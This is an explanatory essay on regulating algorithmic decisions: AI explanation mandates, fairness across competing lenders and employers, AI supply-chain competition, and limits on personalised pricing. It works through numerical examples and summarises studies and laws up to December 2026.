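An explanation mandate requires firms to tell people why an algorithm made a decision about them, such as which facts raised a driver's insurance premium. Each customer learns only about her own case, whereas publishing the algorithm would reveal how it treats everyone. Consumer advocates increasingly call for such mandates. *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2025) argues that requiring full explanations can leave customers worse off because it changes how firms compete on price and quality.

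### Two insurers and their customers

The model has two firms, such as two insurers that use AI to set their rates. Every customer buys from one of them. In the model's simplest form, her utility is

utility = V + θq − p − t(1 − ξ)|x − e|

- V is what any policy is worth to her.
- q is the quality of the firm's product, for example how accurate its AI is.
- θ is how much she cares about quality. It is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across customers.
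- p is the price.
- |x − e| is how badly the firm's way of explaining suits her case. Her case, x, and the firm's method, e, are both points on a line from 0 to 1.
- ξ is how full the explanations are, from 0 (the firm explains well only the cases that suit its method) to 1 (it explains every case well).
- t is how much a poor explanation bothers customers.

The last term of the formula is the misfit cost, which shrinks as explanations get fuller. Each firm's profit is

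profit = pd − βq²

where d is its share of the customers and β is how fast the cost of quality rises.

The regulator first sets a level of explanation. If the rule is optional, each firm then decides whether to adopt that level. Next, the firms choose their quality. They set their prices last because prices are the easiest thing to change. Customers then choose a firm.

### Why full explanations can be worse than partial ones

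In an example with invented numbers, a policy is worth $300 to everyone before counting quality and explanations, and t is $100. Quality is measured by what the customer who cares most about it would pay. A quality of $90 costs an insurer $7.50 per customer in the market, and a quality of $240 costs $53. The two insurers use opposite methods of explanation (e is 0 for one and 1 for the other), so each method suits different customers.

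| | Minimal explanations | Both insurers explain half | Both explain fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | $100 and $100 | $50 and $50 | $160 and $80 |
| Quality | $90 and $90 | $90 and $90 | $240 and $0 |
| Profit per customer in the market | $42.50 each | $17.50 each | $53 and $27 |
| Average customer's utility | $220 | $282.50 | $273 |

With minimal explanations, each insurer can charge a high price because the customers its method suits would get a poor explanation if they switched. Half explanations halve this drawback of switching, so the insurers cut their prices from $100 to $50. As long as customers choose the insurer whose explanations suit them, the price is t(1 − ξ) and quality doesn't change. The average customer gains $62.50, of which $50 comes from the lower price and only $12.50 from the better explanation.

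With full explanations, customers no longer mind which insurer explains their premium. Two insurers of equal quality would then undercut each other until they earned nothing, so they choose different levels of quality. One invests heavily in quality and charges $160, while the other offers the minimum for $80. Customers split between the two levels of quality, and both prices are higher than when explanations are half complete. In the example, this change happens once explanations are a little more than half complete, because an insurer can then earn more by investing in quality than by matching its rival.

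The average customer is $9 worse off with full explanations than with half. The third or so who care most about quality gain on average, and the rest lose. Insurers earn more with full explanations, so a regulator who counted profits as well as customers' utility would choose them, while one who counted only customers' utility would choose half. Mohammadi and colleagues used total welfare in an early version of the model, but the published article is about consumers.

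The advantage of half explanations isn't guaranteed. At that level, the insurers could also reach an equilibrium where they divide customers by quality. Both insurers would then earn more, and customers would be better off with full explanations. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium a real market would reach.

In the early form of the model, firms could leave the market if the regulator demanded too much explanation, which would leave everyone worse off. In the example, two insurers of equal quality would stop making a profit when explanations were 85% complete. But by that point either insurer could do better by changing its quality, so higher prices are more likely than both firms leaving.

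The published article also allows that mandated explanations could harm consumers by lowering product quality. In *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers*, Davis quotes Malik as saying that customers "might prefer that companies don't explain everything, which could lead to better products".

### When a mandate changes nothing, and when it helps

The results differ if both insurers use the same method of explaining. When they explain equally fully, a customer's misfit cost is the same at either insurer, so it doesn't affect her choice. Customers divide by quality however full the explanations are, and prices, quality and profits are the same as in the last column of the table. Moving from minimal to full explanations saves the average customer $25 in misfit cost.

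The insurers don't need a mandate to explain fully, because either would lose customers if only its rival explained. If both explain fully and the cheaper insurer then stops, its profit falls from $27 to about $21 per customer in the market. If the better insurer stops instead, its profit falls from $53 to about $43. An optional rule, or no rule, therefore works as well as a mandate.

If the insurers use different methods, an optional rule can fail. Suppose the regulator recommends half explanations and both insurers start from the first column of the table. The first to adopt them would earn $42.14 instead of $42.50, because its rival would respond with a lower price. The second would earn $17.50 if it followed and about $20 if it didn't. Neither adopts the recommendation, so customers miss the $62.50 they would have gained under a mandate. A mandate helps here because most of the customers'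 gain comes from the insurers' profits.

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that flexible rules are better than either full transparency or no regulation. According to Davis, these rules would make explanations optional and let firms offer different levels. The example suggests that making explanations optional could be a mistake in some markets. To identify those markets, a regulator would need to know how similar the firms' methods are, how much customers care about explanations and what quality costs, most of which firms know better than the regulator does.

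### Equal explanations can have unequal benefits

A mandate can make both firms give equally full explanations, but some customers may benefit more than others. Suppose both insurers explain premiums mainly by driving history, which suits a customer in the middle of the line. Premiums in a protected group depend more on other facts, such as gaps in earlier cover, so its members are at one end of the line. With half explanations, a customer at that end has a misfit cost of $25 and one in the middle has none. This difference can arise even when both insurers comply with the rule and their algorithms predict equally well for both groups.

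The cost is the same for everyone only if explanations are complete. The regulator may not want to require complete explanations, because doing so can raise prices, as in the example with different methods. Complete explanations may also be impossible. According to the Lamarr Institute's *Explanation good, all good?*, nobody can currently make a black-box model (one too complex for people to follow) fully transparent, even to experts. A rule requiring full transparency would force firms to give up such models.

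A regulator who cares mainly about the protected group could require explanations that suit that group's cases, even if they suit other customers less well. This would move the insurers' method, e, towards the group instead of raising ξ for everyone.

### If explanations cost money or make predictions worse

In the model's simplest form, explanations cost firms nothing. Free software can produce them, but a firm may also need staff to check them and answer questions. If each explanation cost $10, both insurers in the first two columns of the table would add $10 to their prices, so customers would pay the whole cost. The insurers would pay a fixed cost, such as a new computer system, out of their profits. With half explanations, each insurer would make a loss if its fixed cost exceeded $17.50 per customer in the market.

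The formula also assumes that firms can explain more without predicting less accurately. This is reasonable if a firm keeps its model and adds software that describes it, but not if the law requires a model simple enough for customers to understand. If half explanations in the example required simpler models that cut both insurers' quality from $90 to $60, the average customer would lose $15 of the $62.50 gain.

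In the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Walter Zhang of the Wharton School describes his research on firms that may target customers only with rules they can state in a sentence, such as a 10% discount for people in Philadelphia. He expects this restriction to reduce profits, but says its effect on customers depends on competition. When firms compete, they may use an accurate model to offer better deals, so customers can lose if the law bans it. A monopolist may use the same model to charge each customer as much as possible, so a ban can help customers. Zhang adds that simple rules can discriminate more than complex ones because they make cruder distinctions between people.

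### Explanations that let people contest mistakes

In the model, an explanation is a product feature that makes a customer more satisfied with a decision but never changes the decision. In practice, an explanation may show a driver that her insurer has recorded someone else's accident as hers. She can then ask for a lower premium, which may be worth far more to her than understanding the old one.

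Suppose one customer in 20 pays $400 too much because of a mistake like this, and the insurers refund anyone who complains. Suppose also that full explanations reveal every mistake and half explanations reveal half of them, so the average customer gets back $20 with full explanations and $10 with half. If prices don't change, this is just enough to reverse the ranking in the table: average utility is about $293 with full explanations and $292.50 with half. The insurers would probably try to raise prices to recover some of the refunds, but customers with mistakes in their records would still gain. If such mistakes are more common in a protected group, the benefits would go mainly to its members.

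An explanation that customers like may not help them contest a decision. To contest one, a driver needs to see the facts the insurer used about her, and the insurer must have a duty to correct any that are wrong. A general account of how premiums work doesn't show her those facts or oblige the insurer to correct them.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose basing a duty to disclose on how accurate an algorithm's proxies are and on the pattern of its errors. A proxy is a fact that stands in for what the firm wants to know, such as a credit score used to predict careful driving. They would sometimes require disclosure even when a firm objects that this would reveal trade secrets or might let people game its algorithm, since such objections can hide self-serving behaviour.

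### Explanations for a regulator

Customers may not be the best audience for explanations. A regulator checking whether a lender's model disadvantages a group can ask for technical information that would mean little to a borrower. Rambachan and colleagues assume the regulator can audit the model fully, whereas Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, assume she can understand only a short summary of it. She can either restrict lenders to simple models that she can fully understand, or allow complex models and set conditions on the summary.

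The researchers tested both policies on about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. A complex model used 518 facts from each file to predict whether the person would repay over the next two years. A simple model used a weighted sum of five. Neither model used race or ethnicity. The researchers estimated those from names and addresses to measure gaps between groups. They assumed that a lender would approve everyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 85%.

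In the audits, the regulator summarises the complex model as the weighted sum of five facts that comes closest to its scores. She then tells the lender what the five weights must be. The lender adjusts its scores to match and leaves the rest of the model alone. For example, the lender's own model gave a weight of 0.256 to the percentage of a person's accounts that had ever been overdue, and in one audit the regulator reduced this to 0.143. For someone with ten percentage points more overdue accounts, the change lowered the predicted chance of default by 1.1 percentage points.

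| Policy | Gap in approval rates between majority and minority applicants | Share of the variation in repayment that the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 points | 28% |
| Simple model | 1.8 points | 15% |
| Complex model with a general audit | 0.9 points | 21% |
| Complex model with a targeted audit | about 0 | 21% |

Both audits gave a smaller gap and better predictions than the simple model. Even when the regulator designed the simple model herself, a gap of 1 point remained. The general audit covered the five facts that best predict repayment, such as past overdue payments. The targeted audit covered the five that best predict whether someone belongs to a minority, such as the average limit on their credit cards.

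Suppose an employer's model adds ten points for a degree and subtracts eight for a career gap. Half of the applicants have a degree. One in five has a career gap, and most of those are women. Degrees account for more than twice as much of the variation in scores as career gaps do, so in a general audit, an auditor who could ask only one question would ask about degrees and find nothing wrong. In an audit aimed at differences between men and women, the auditor would ask about career gaps and find the penalty.

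Blattner and colleagues also work out when a regulator should prefer complex models. Let f be the prediction the lender would like to use and r the one the regulator would like it to use. She does better with a complex model and an audit if

average of (f − r − a)² < average of (r − b)²

where a is the closest simple approximation to the disagreement, f − r, and b is the closest simple approximation to r. In other words, the disagreement must be easier to describe in a few facts than the whole ideal model. If the regulator objects only to how a lender treats career gaps, one question may be enough. If she objects to hundreds of small features of the model, a simple model may be safer.

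The simple model predicted poorly mostly because it used so few facts. A weighted sum of all 518 facts predicted 26% of the variation in repayment, almost as much as the more complex method's 28%. A lender could therefore use a simple type of formula and lose little accuracy, but a customer could hardly follow an explanation with 518 parts.

In a second test, the regulator cared about defaults in a recession instead of gaps between groups. Complex models with audits again did better than the five-fact model, although the choice of facts to audit mattered less.

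These results are better evidence about the regulator's and lender's aims than about borrowers' utility, since the approval gap may have closed partly because the lender approved fewer applicants from the group with the higher approval rate. The test also keeps the lender's data and spending fixed, so it does not show whether the lender would spend less on accuracy, as in Fu and colleagues' model.

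The audits might also work less well on a lender that wanted to discriminate. The lender in the test cares only about accuracy, so it has no reason to hide anything. A prejudiced lender that knew which five facts the audit covered could use other facts to turn people away. Blattner and colleagues acknowledge earlier research showing that simple explanations can miss important features of a model. A regulator could make evasion harder by changing her questions or checking approval rates later.

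*Regulating Algorithms*, by Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), considers when to carry out such checks. A regulator can inspect an algorithm after the firm has trained it but before anyone uses it, which is impossible for decisions that depend on a loan officer's judgement. She can then prevent harm instead of punishing it, and avoids blaming a lender for defaults that a recession caused. But inspecting every model before use may cost too much, especially if she needs the training data. A cheaper option is to set the same standard in advance and inspect a model only if its results look bad.

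## Does a rule that works for one firm work for a market?

Regulators usually check fairness one firm at a time, but people apply to several firms. If a borrower needs one loan, her chance of getting it depends on how the lenders' decisions combine. Even if two lenders each treat good applicants from both groups equally, far more of one group can end up without a loan.

### Two fair lenders in an unequal market

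*Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz, 2025) extends equal opportunity from a single lender to a market. A market satisfies *equal opportunity under competition* if the same share of good applicants in each group gets an offer from at least one lender.

Suppose two lenders each reject 20% of the good applicants in each group, so both comply with equal opportunity. Each has plenty of data on the regular group and trains its own model for it, so their mistakes on that group are unrelated. Neither has enough data on the protected group, so both buy the same model and make the same mistakes.

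| Out of 100 good applicants | Lender A rejects | Lender B rejects | Both reject | At least one approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular group, separate models | 20 | 20 | 4 | 96 |
| Protected group, shared model | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

A regular applicant gets a second chance at the second lender, but a protected applicant gets the same answer twice. In general,

P(both reject a good applicant) = β₁β₂ + ρσ₁σ₂

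where β₁ and β₂ are the shares of good applicants that each lender rejects, σ is √(β(1 − β)) for each lender, and ρ is the correlation between their decisions (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical). Equal opportunity makes β₁ and β₂ the same for both groups but leaves ρ free to differ. The gap between the groups is σ₁σ₂ times the difference in ρ, which in the example is 0.4 × 0.4 × 1, or 16 percentage points.

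A gap can also open if the lenders serve different people. Suppose each lender uses its own models for both groups, but half of the protected applicants live where only one of the lenders operates. Then 12 out of 100 good protected applicants get no offer, compared with 4 out of 100 in the regular group. In both cases the gap shrinks as predictions improve, because the lenders reject fewer good applicants and so fewer are left without an offer.

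In these figures, a second offer has no value, although it may let a borrower choose a lower interest rate. If two offers are worth more than twice as much as one, the group with the shared model becomes the better-off group, because 80 of its members get both offers, compared with 64 in the regular group. That might happen if a borrower with only one offer had to pay nearly as much in interest as the loan was worth to her.

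### When correcting each lender widens the gap

An equal opportunity rule can make an equal market unequal. Suppose lender A serves everyone and lender B serves only the regular group. A approves every good protected applicant but rejects 20% of the good regular ones. B makes no mistakes, so it lends to the people A wrongly rejects, and every good applicant gets a loan.

A regulator then orders A to close its gap. Gradwohl and colleagues show that, for some data, A's best way to comply is to reject 20% of the good protected applicants as well. Those applicants have no other lender to turn to, and the regular group gains nothing. A's own figures become equal through levelling down.

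A wider market gap isn't always harmful, however. In another of their examples, 10% of the good applicants in each group get no offer from either lender. Each lender then corrects its own gap by approving some regular applicants it used to reject. If the lenders choose them at random, the share of good regular applicants with no offer falls to 2.5%, while the protected group's share stays at 10%. The market gap grows from zero to 7.5 points, but no good applicant loses a loan.

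Gradwohl and colleagues looked for the effect in about 890,000 loans made through the platform Lending Club. The data didn't include race or sex, so they compared people with and without a mortgage. They trained two simple models to predict repayment, corrected them with Fairlearn, and checked whether the market gap had grown. They repeated this 500 times for each amount of training data.

| How the two lenders differ | Market gap grew, 300 training examples | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
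|---|---|---|---|
| Different methods, same data | 79% of runs | 54% | 30% |
| Same method, different data | 79% | 40% | 16% |
| Different methods and data | 78% | 40% | 17% |
| One serves only people with a mortgage | 56% | 8% | 0% |

Correcting each lender usually made the market less equal when there was little data, but usually didn't with 100,000 examples. A large bank would have at least that many. The table shows how often the gap grew, but not by how much. In the one run that the paper describes in detail, the market gap rose from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points, while the more unequal lender's own gap fell from 3.4 to 1.0. So the effect occurs with real loans, but there is no evidence yet that it is large.

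### Whether real firms reject the same people

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) followed 3.4 million job applicants across 156 employers that all used screening software from one company, pymetrics. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software rejected 4% for all ten, more than would be expected by chance. In a simulation, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been unrelated. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, which didn't share a screening system, and the rejections looked unrelated.

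Bommasani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well, so they couldn't measure equal opportunity under competition. That measure also depends on whether firms' mistakes overlap more for one group than for another. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) compared people's and algorithms' judgements of skin images. The people's mistakes overlapped more than the algorithms' did, but the overlap differed by skin tone only among the algorithms.

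Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared algorithms exclude more people. If the number of jobs is fixed, the first employer hires the top candidate and the next hires the runner-up, so sharing an algorithm doesn't change how many people end up without a job. This is a good objection for jobs and college places but a weaker one for loans, because a bank can often lend to everyone who passes its threshold.

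Even when the number of places is fixed, a group can lose out if its scores are more alike across firms than another group's. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2025) prove this in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets* for colleges that each rank the groups equally. Suppose 100 regular and 100 protected students compete for 100 places, split evenly between two equally popular colleges. The protected students get the same score at both colleges, while the regular students' two scores are unrelated. To fill its places, each college offers places to the top 38% of each group, which satisfies demographic parity. But 62 regular students get a place and only 38 protected students do. If both groups' scores were unrelated across colleges, each group would get 50 places.

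One remedy is to give each firm a separately trained model. If three lenders each reject 20% of good applicants and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.8% of good applicants are rejected by all three. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies whether a supplier could achieve something similar with a single dataset. Retraining on the same data helps when the mistakes come from chance in the training process, but not when the data contain nobody from a small group of qualified people, because then nothing in the data would lead a model to accept them.

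### When only some firms comply

In the examples so far, every lender obeys the rule. In *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance*, Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton (2021) simulated a job market in which some employers adopt demographic parity and the others hire the applicants with the highest scores. In each round, every applicant applies to one employer, and each of the 50 employers hires ten people. One group of applicants has lower scores on average, either because its members have fewer skills or because the scores are biased against them.

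If applicants choose employers at random, the gap closes in proportion to the share of employers that comply, so half of it closes when half of them comply. But applicants have reason to be selective. In the main version, each group gradually moves towards whichever type of employer accepts more of its members, so the disadvantaged group moves towards employers that comply and the advantaged group towards those that don't.

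Compliance by 80% of employers closed only about half of the gap when the disadvantaged group made up a quarter of the population, and none of it when the group made up half. To see how compliance can have no effect, suppose, using invented numbers, that the group gets 210 of the 500 jobs without a rule. Forty employers then start giving it half of their 400 jobs, which makes 200. Meanwhile, advantaged applicants crowd into the other ten employers, which give the disadvantaged group only 10 of their 100 jobs, so its total is still 210.

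In these cases, the employers that comply match their hires to the mix of all applicants in the market. If they instead matched their hires to their own applicants, an employer with applicants only from the disadvantaged group could give every job to that group. A group that makes up a quarter of the population would then reach full parity once about 30% of employers complied. But the remaining employers would hire nobody from the group, because none of its members would apply to them. This outcome would meet the aim of equal employment but not the aim of mixed workplaces.

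An audit of one employer can also be misleading. Applicants keep moving between employers that follow the rule and employers that ignore it until their group's chance of being hired is the same at both. An auditor who compares hiring rates may therefore see little difference between the two types of employer.

Dai and colleagues don't present the simulation as a realistic labour market. Its applicants care only about their chance of being hired. Real applicants also care about pay and location, so they would probably sort themselves less completely. In a version where each group had only a slight, fixed preference, employers that matched the whole market still closed less than their share of the gap, but workplaces stayed mixed.

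### Competition on price and on quality

Competition affects prices and quality, as well as who gets an offer. The two insurers in Mohammadi and colleagues' study responded to an explanation rule by changing both. In markets for AI products, the firms' supplier responds too. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a market in which one company owns a large general-purpose AI model and two firms build competing products on it, such as legal assistants. Each firm can improve its product by *fine-tuning*, which means training the model further on the firm's own data.

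Demand for firm i's product is

dᵢ = 1 − pᵢ − θₚ(pᵢ − pⱼ) + qᵢ + θ_q(qᵢ − qⱼ)

where p is price, q is quality, and j is the rival. The larger θₚ is, the more readily customers switch to the cheaper product, and the larger θ_q is, the more readily they switch to the better one. A rule that makes firms show full prices upfront would raise θₚ. Action against false claims about what a product can do would raise θ_q.

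The model's owner first sets two prices, one for fine-tuning and one for each use of the model. The firms then decide how much data to prepare and use for fine-tuning, and finally set their own prices. The owner's computing costs and the firms' data-preparation costs both rise faster than the amount of data.

Stronger price competition lowers prices, but it also reduces what a firm earns from each customer that better quality attracts. Firms therefore have less reason to pay for fine-tuning. The owner responds by charging less for it, which wins back some of the lost quality. Customers gain overall only if

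computing cost + 2 × data-preparation cost > a threshold

The example below applies the model's formulas to invented numbers. In it, θₚ is twice as high under strong price competition as under weak price competition. Customers' utility is what the products are worth to them minus what they pay.

| Computing cost | Price competition | Price | Value added by fine-tuning | Customers' total utility |
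|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | $99 | $71 | $51,800 |
| Low | Strong | $91 | $58 | $44,600 |
| High | Weak | $75 | $12 | $13,900 |
| High | Strong | $72 | $12 | $16,000 |

When computing is cheap, firms do a lot of fine-tuning, so the policy can greatly reduce quality. The price falls by $8, but the product becomes worth $13 less. Each firm's profit rises from about $6,100 to $8,000 because it spends less on data and fine-tuning, so firms might support a policy that harms their customers. When computing is expensive, firms do little fine-tuning anyway, and customers mostly just pay less.

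Stronger competition on quality always helps customers in this theoretical model. Firms fine-tune more, and in some cases their prices also fall because the AI model's owner charges less for each use. The owner's profits always rise, but the firms' profits always fall, so the firms have reason to resist stronger competition.

Subsidies for computing are worth their cost to the public only when computing and data preparation are fairly cheap. As computing costs fall, subsidies become more likely to be worthwhile, while policies that sharpen price competition become less likely to help.

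The model has only one AI supplier. If firms could switch to another supplier, competition might change the price of fine-tuning and move the threshold. The threshold also depends on how strongly customers respond to price and quality, so a regulator can't apply the model's result without estimating those responses.

### What a regulator would have to measure

To detect the gap in the two-lender example, a regulator would need to link each person's applications across firms and count how many people in each group get no offer from anyone. Bommasani and colleagues suggest getting the linked data from vendors of screening software, which already hold results for the same applicants at many employers. Counting the vendors isn't enough, because models from different vendors can reject the same people.

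To measure equal opportunity under competition, a regulator also needs to know which applicants would have repaid. An applicant whom one lender rejects can still show that she is a good borrower by repaying another. But the measure concerns applicants whom every lender rejects, and they never get that chance. The regulator would have to estimate their repayment rate or arrange for lenders to approve a small random sample of them.

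It is easier to count each firm's customers as a share of the whole group. Thibodeau and colleagues proved that if the gap in this measure is small at every firm, the gap in the market is also small, because each customer counts at only one firm. Small gaps in approvals don't guarantee this, because several firms can approve the same person. If borrowers with two offers split evenly in the two-lender example, each lender ends up with 48 of the 100 good regular applicants and 40 of the 100 good protected ones, a difference that didn't show in the approval rates. However, this measure makes each lender partly responsible for what its rivals do and for who applies.

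A count of borrowers also does not measure the terms of their loans. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (2025) models two banks, one with a stricter limit on risk. Minority borrowers are as creditworthy on average as the majority but end up with only the other bank's expensive loans, and they all still count as served. In that model, a modest temporary subsidy or partial guarantee lets the stricter bank learn their true risk and start lending to them.

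Market totals can't replace checks on individual firms, because gaps at different firms may cancel out. Across all the positions Bommasani and colleagues studied, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, which passes the four-fifths test. When they tested each position separately, about 11% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

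For AI products, a regulator would need to know what computing and data preparation cost, what the model's owner charges for fine-tuning, and how good the products are. Prices alone can mislead the regulator. In the low-cost example, stronger competition lowered the price by 8% but also lowered customers' utility by 14%.

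## Do limits on personalised prices help consumers?

Personalised pricing means using data about a customer, such as her past purchases or location, to set the price she is charged. Opponents call it "surveillance pricing", and since 2025 New York, Maryland and several other American states and cities have passed laws to restrict it. The effect of such a law depends largely on what a seller would charge if it had to give everyone the same price.

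### One seller, one price

Suppose a seller with no costs has two customers, one who would pay up to $10 for the product and one who would pay up to $4. With a single price, the seller earns $10 by charging $10 or $8 by charging $4, so it charges $10 and the second customer goes without. If it knew what each customer would pay, it would charge them $10 and $4, and both would buy. A ban on personalised pricing would cost this seller $4 and help neither customer. It would probably hurt the second one, because a real seller can only estimate what he would pay and would have to charge him a bit less than $4 to be sure of the sale.

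Now suppose one customer would pay up to $10 and three would pay up to $4. Charging $4 earns the seller $16, while charging $10 still earns only $10. The single price is therefore $4, everyone buys, and the first customer gains $6 of utility. Under perfect personalised pricing, she would pay $10 and lose that gain. Here a ban helps her at the seller's expense.

With two kinds of customer and no costs, the seller chooses the low price if

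share of customers who would pay the high price < low price / high price

In these examples the cut-off is 4/10, or 40%. The share is 50% in the first market and 25% in the second.

Real sellers have some data about their customers but don't know exactly how much each would pay. Suppose a seller has three customers who would pay up to $10 and three who would pay up to $4, and learns that four of them are students, including one of the $10 customers and all three of the $4 customers.

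| What the seller knows | Prices | Customers who buy | Customers' total utility | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | $10 | 3 | $0 | $30 |
| Who is a student | $4 for students, $10 for others | 6 | $6 | $36 |
| What each customer would pay | $4 or $10 | 6 | $0 | $42 |

In the example, customers gain when the seller has rough data about them, but lose that gain when the data are perfect. A law that stopped the seller from asking who is a student would therefore cost customers $6, while a law that only stopped it from learning anything more would save them $6. Whether real markets follow this pattern is disputed. The *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), concludes from limited research that consumers are less likely to benefit as personalised pricing gets more sophisticated.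 In *Fine Print for Every Price* (2026), Gilman, a former FTC staff member, replies that none of the studies the FTC cites reports such a trend. Gilman also quotes a warning from one of those studies, by Dubé and Misra, that "some data restrictions may not per se improve consumer welfare".

The customer who would pay $10 may be desperate rather than rich. The FTC's examples of worrying practices include a hotel that charges a guest more because she is travelling to a funeral, and a ride-hailing company that charges more for an emergency trip to hospital. A ban can therefore protect desperate people, even though the people it prices out may be poorer on average.

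### Limiting the gap between prices

A regulator could let prices differ by up to a set amount, as a middle course between a ban and no rule. Suppose a seller with no costs serves 100 people in a richer group, whose values for the product are spread evenly from $0 to $20, and 100 in a poorer group, whose values are spread evenly from $0 to $6. The seller knows nothing about a customer except which group they belong to.

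| Largest gap allowed | Richer group's price | Poorer group's price | Richer group's utility | Poorer group's utility | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $10.00 | $3.00 | $250 | $75 | $650 |
| $4 | $7.69 | $3.69 | $379 | $44 | $615 |
| $1 | $5.38 | $4.38 | $534 | $22 | $512 |
| None | $10.00 | nobody buys | $250 | $0 | $500 |

Customers as a whole do best when the seller may charge the groups slightly different prices. If it must charge them the same price, it stops selling to the poorer group and goes back to charging the richer group $10. The poorer group is then worse off than with no rule, and the richer group is no better off.

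Every version of the rule hurts the poorer group, because each tightening raises the price they pay. If the regulator wants to help that group, the rule does the opposite long before the seller stops selling to them. Whether customers as a whole gain depends on how different the groups are. If the product were worth up to $8 to people in the poorer group, the seller would respond to an equal-price rule by charging everyone $5.71, and the richer group would gain more than the poorer group lost.

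### When sellers compete

How limits on personalised prices affect customers depends on whether firms compete, as Walter Zhang said of simple discount rules. *Algorithmic Pricing and Regulation* (2026), a game-theoretic analysis from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, starts from the same idea. It compares three tools. Direct limits narrow the prices a firm may set, enforcement changes the penalty a firm expects for breaking the rules, and transparency changes how much the enforcer can see.

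The example below uses a standard model from Thisse and Vives (1988), one of the studies the analysis builds on. A street has a shop at each end and 100 customers spread evenly between them. The shops have no costs. Walking the whole street is as bad for a customer as paying $10, and walking half of it is as bad as paying $5.

If the product is worth $20 to everyone and each shop has a single price, both charge $10. A shop could win customers midway between them by charging less, but it would earn less from customers nearby. With personalised prices, it can offer a lower price to people who live further away without cutting the price for those nearby. Its rival does the same, so customers in the middle pay almost nothing. Only customers right next to a shop still pay close to $10.

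| | Product worth $20 | Product worth $8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single prices: average price paid | $10.00 | $4.00 |
| Single prices: customers who buy | 100 | 80 |
| Single prices: average utility | $7.50 | $1.60 |
| Personalised prices: average price paid | $5.00 | $4.60 |
| Personalised prices: customers who buy | 100 | 100 |
| Personalised prices: average utility | $12.50 | $0.90 |

When the product is worth only $8, shops with single prices don't really compete. Each charges $4, and the 20 customers in the middle stay at home because both shops are too far away. Personalised prices bring those 20 in, but they also let each shop charge nearby customers more, and customers lose on average. According to Gilman's summary, a study by Rhodes and Zhou (2024) similarly found that personalised pricing hurts firms and helps consumers under some conditions, and does the reverse under others.

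In the $20 market, banning personalised prices doubles the average price. If they are instead capped at $6, the shops still have to compete for people in the middle, and the average price falls from $5 to $4.20. But the regulator would need to know the shops' costs to set the cap sensibly.

The effect of enforcement depends on the shops' profits. In the $20 market, each shop earns $500 if both use single prices and $250 if both personalise. But each shop earns more by personalising, whatever its rival does. If one posts a single price and the other then personalises, the first earns $125 and the second about $563. Personalising therefore earns a shop about $63 more if its rival uses a single price, and $125 more if its rival personalises.

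If a ban carries a $1,000 fine and the chance of being caught is 5%, the expected fine is $50 and both shops ignore the ban. At 20%, the expected fine is $200 and both obey. At 10%, each shop obeys only if it expects the other to. Strict enforcement doubles the shops' profits at their customers' expense, so firms in a market like this might quietly welcome it. In the $8 market, customers would gain from the same enforcement.

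The GW Regulatory Studies Center treats transparency mainly as an aid to enforcement. If firms have to disclose how they set prices, a regulator is more likely to catch those that break a rule. In the example, the chance could rise from 5% to 20%. Disclosure can also work without any other rule, by changing what customers do. The FTC expects people who know that a price is personalised to hide their data, try another shop or not buy. If enough of them do, the shop may go back to a single price, and disclosure then has the same effect as a ban.

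### When only some sellers can personalise

A law may cover only some sellers in a market. According to the FTC, Rhodes and Zhou find that consumers can be worse off when only some firms personalise than when all or none do.

This is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Two shops with no costs each have 20 loyal customers who never shop elsewhere. Another 60 people buy from whichever shop is cheaper. Everyone values the product at $10.

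If neither shop personalises prices, they keep undercutting each other to win the 60 bargain hunters, and their prices vary between $2.50 and $10. Customers pay $4 on average. If both personalise, loyal customers pay $10 and bargain hunters pay almost nothing, so the average is again $4.

The result is different if only one shop can personalise and the other posts a single price first. The shop with the single price knows that its rival will undercut any price it posts, but only for bargain hunters, so it doesn't compete for them and charges its loyal customers $10. The personalising shop can then charge its own loyal customers $10 and the bargain hunters just under $10, so customers lose nearly all of their utility.

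### The law in December 2026

New York's act requiring firms to disclose personalised prices took effect on 10 November 2025, according to Kelley Drye's *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Law Takes Effect*. *Section 349-A Pricing* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires a firm that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set her price to put the sentence "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" next to it. The act exempts insurers, many financial institutions, and discounts for existing subscribers. Ride-hailing companies may also use a passenger's location without the label if they use it only to calculate the fare from distance and time.

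The state's attorney general must first write to a firm that breaks the rule and give it time to comply. If the firm doesn't, a court can fine it up to $1,000 per violation. A federal court has rejected a free-speech challenge to the act, finding the required sentence "plainly factual", as The Fashion Law's *Algorithmic Pricing on Notice* reports.

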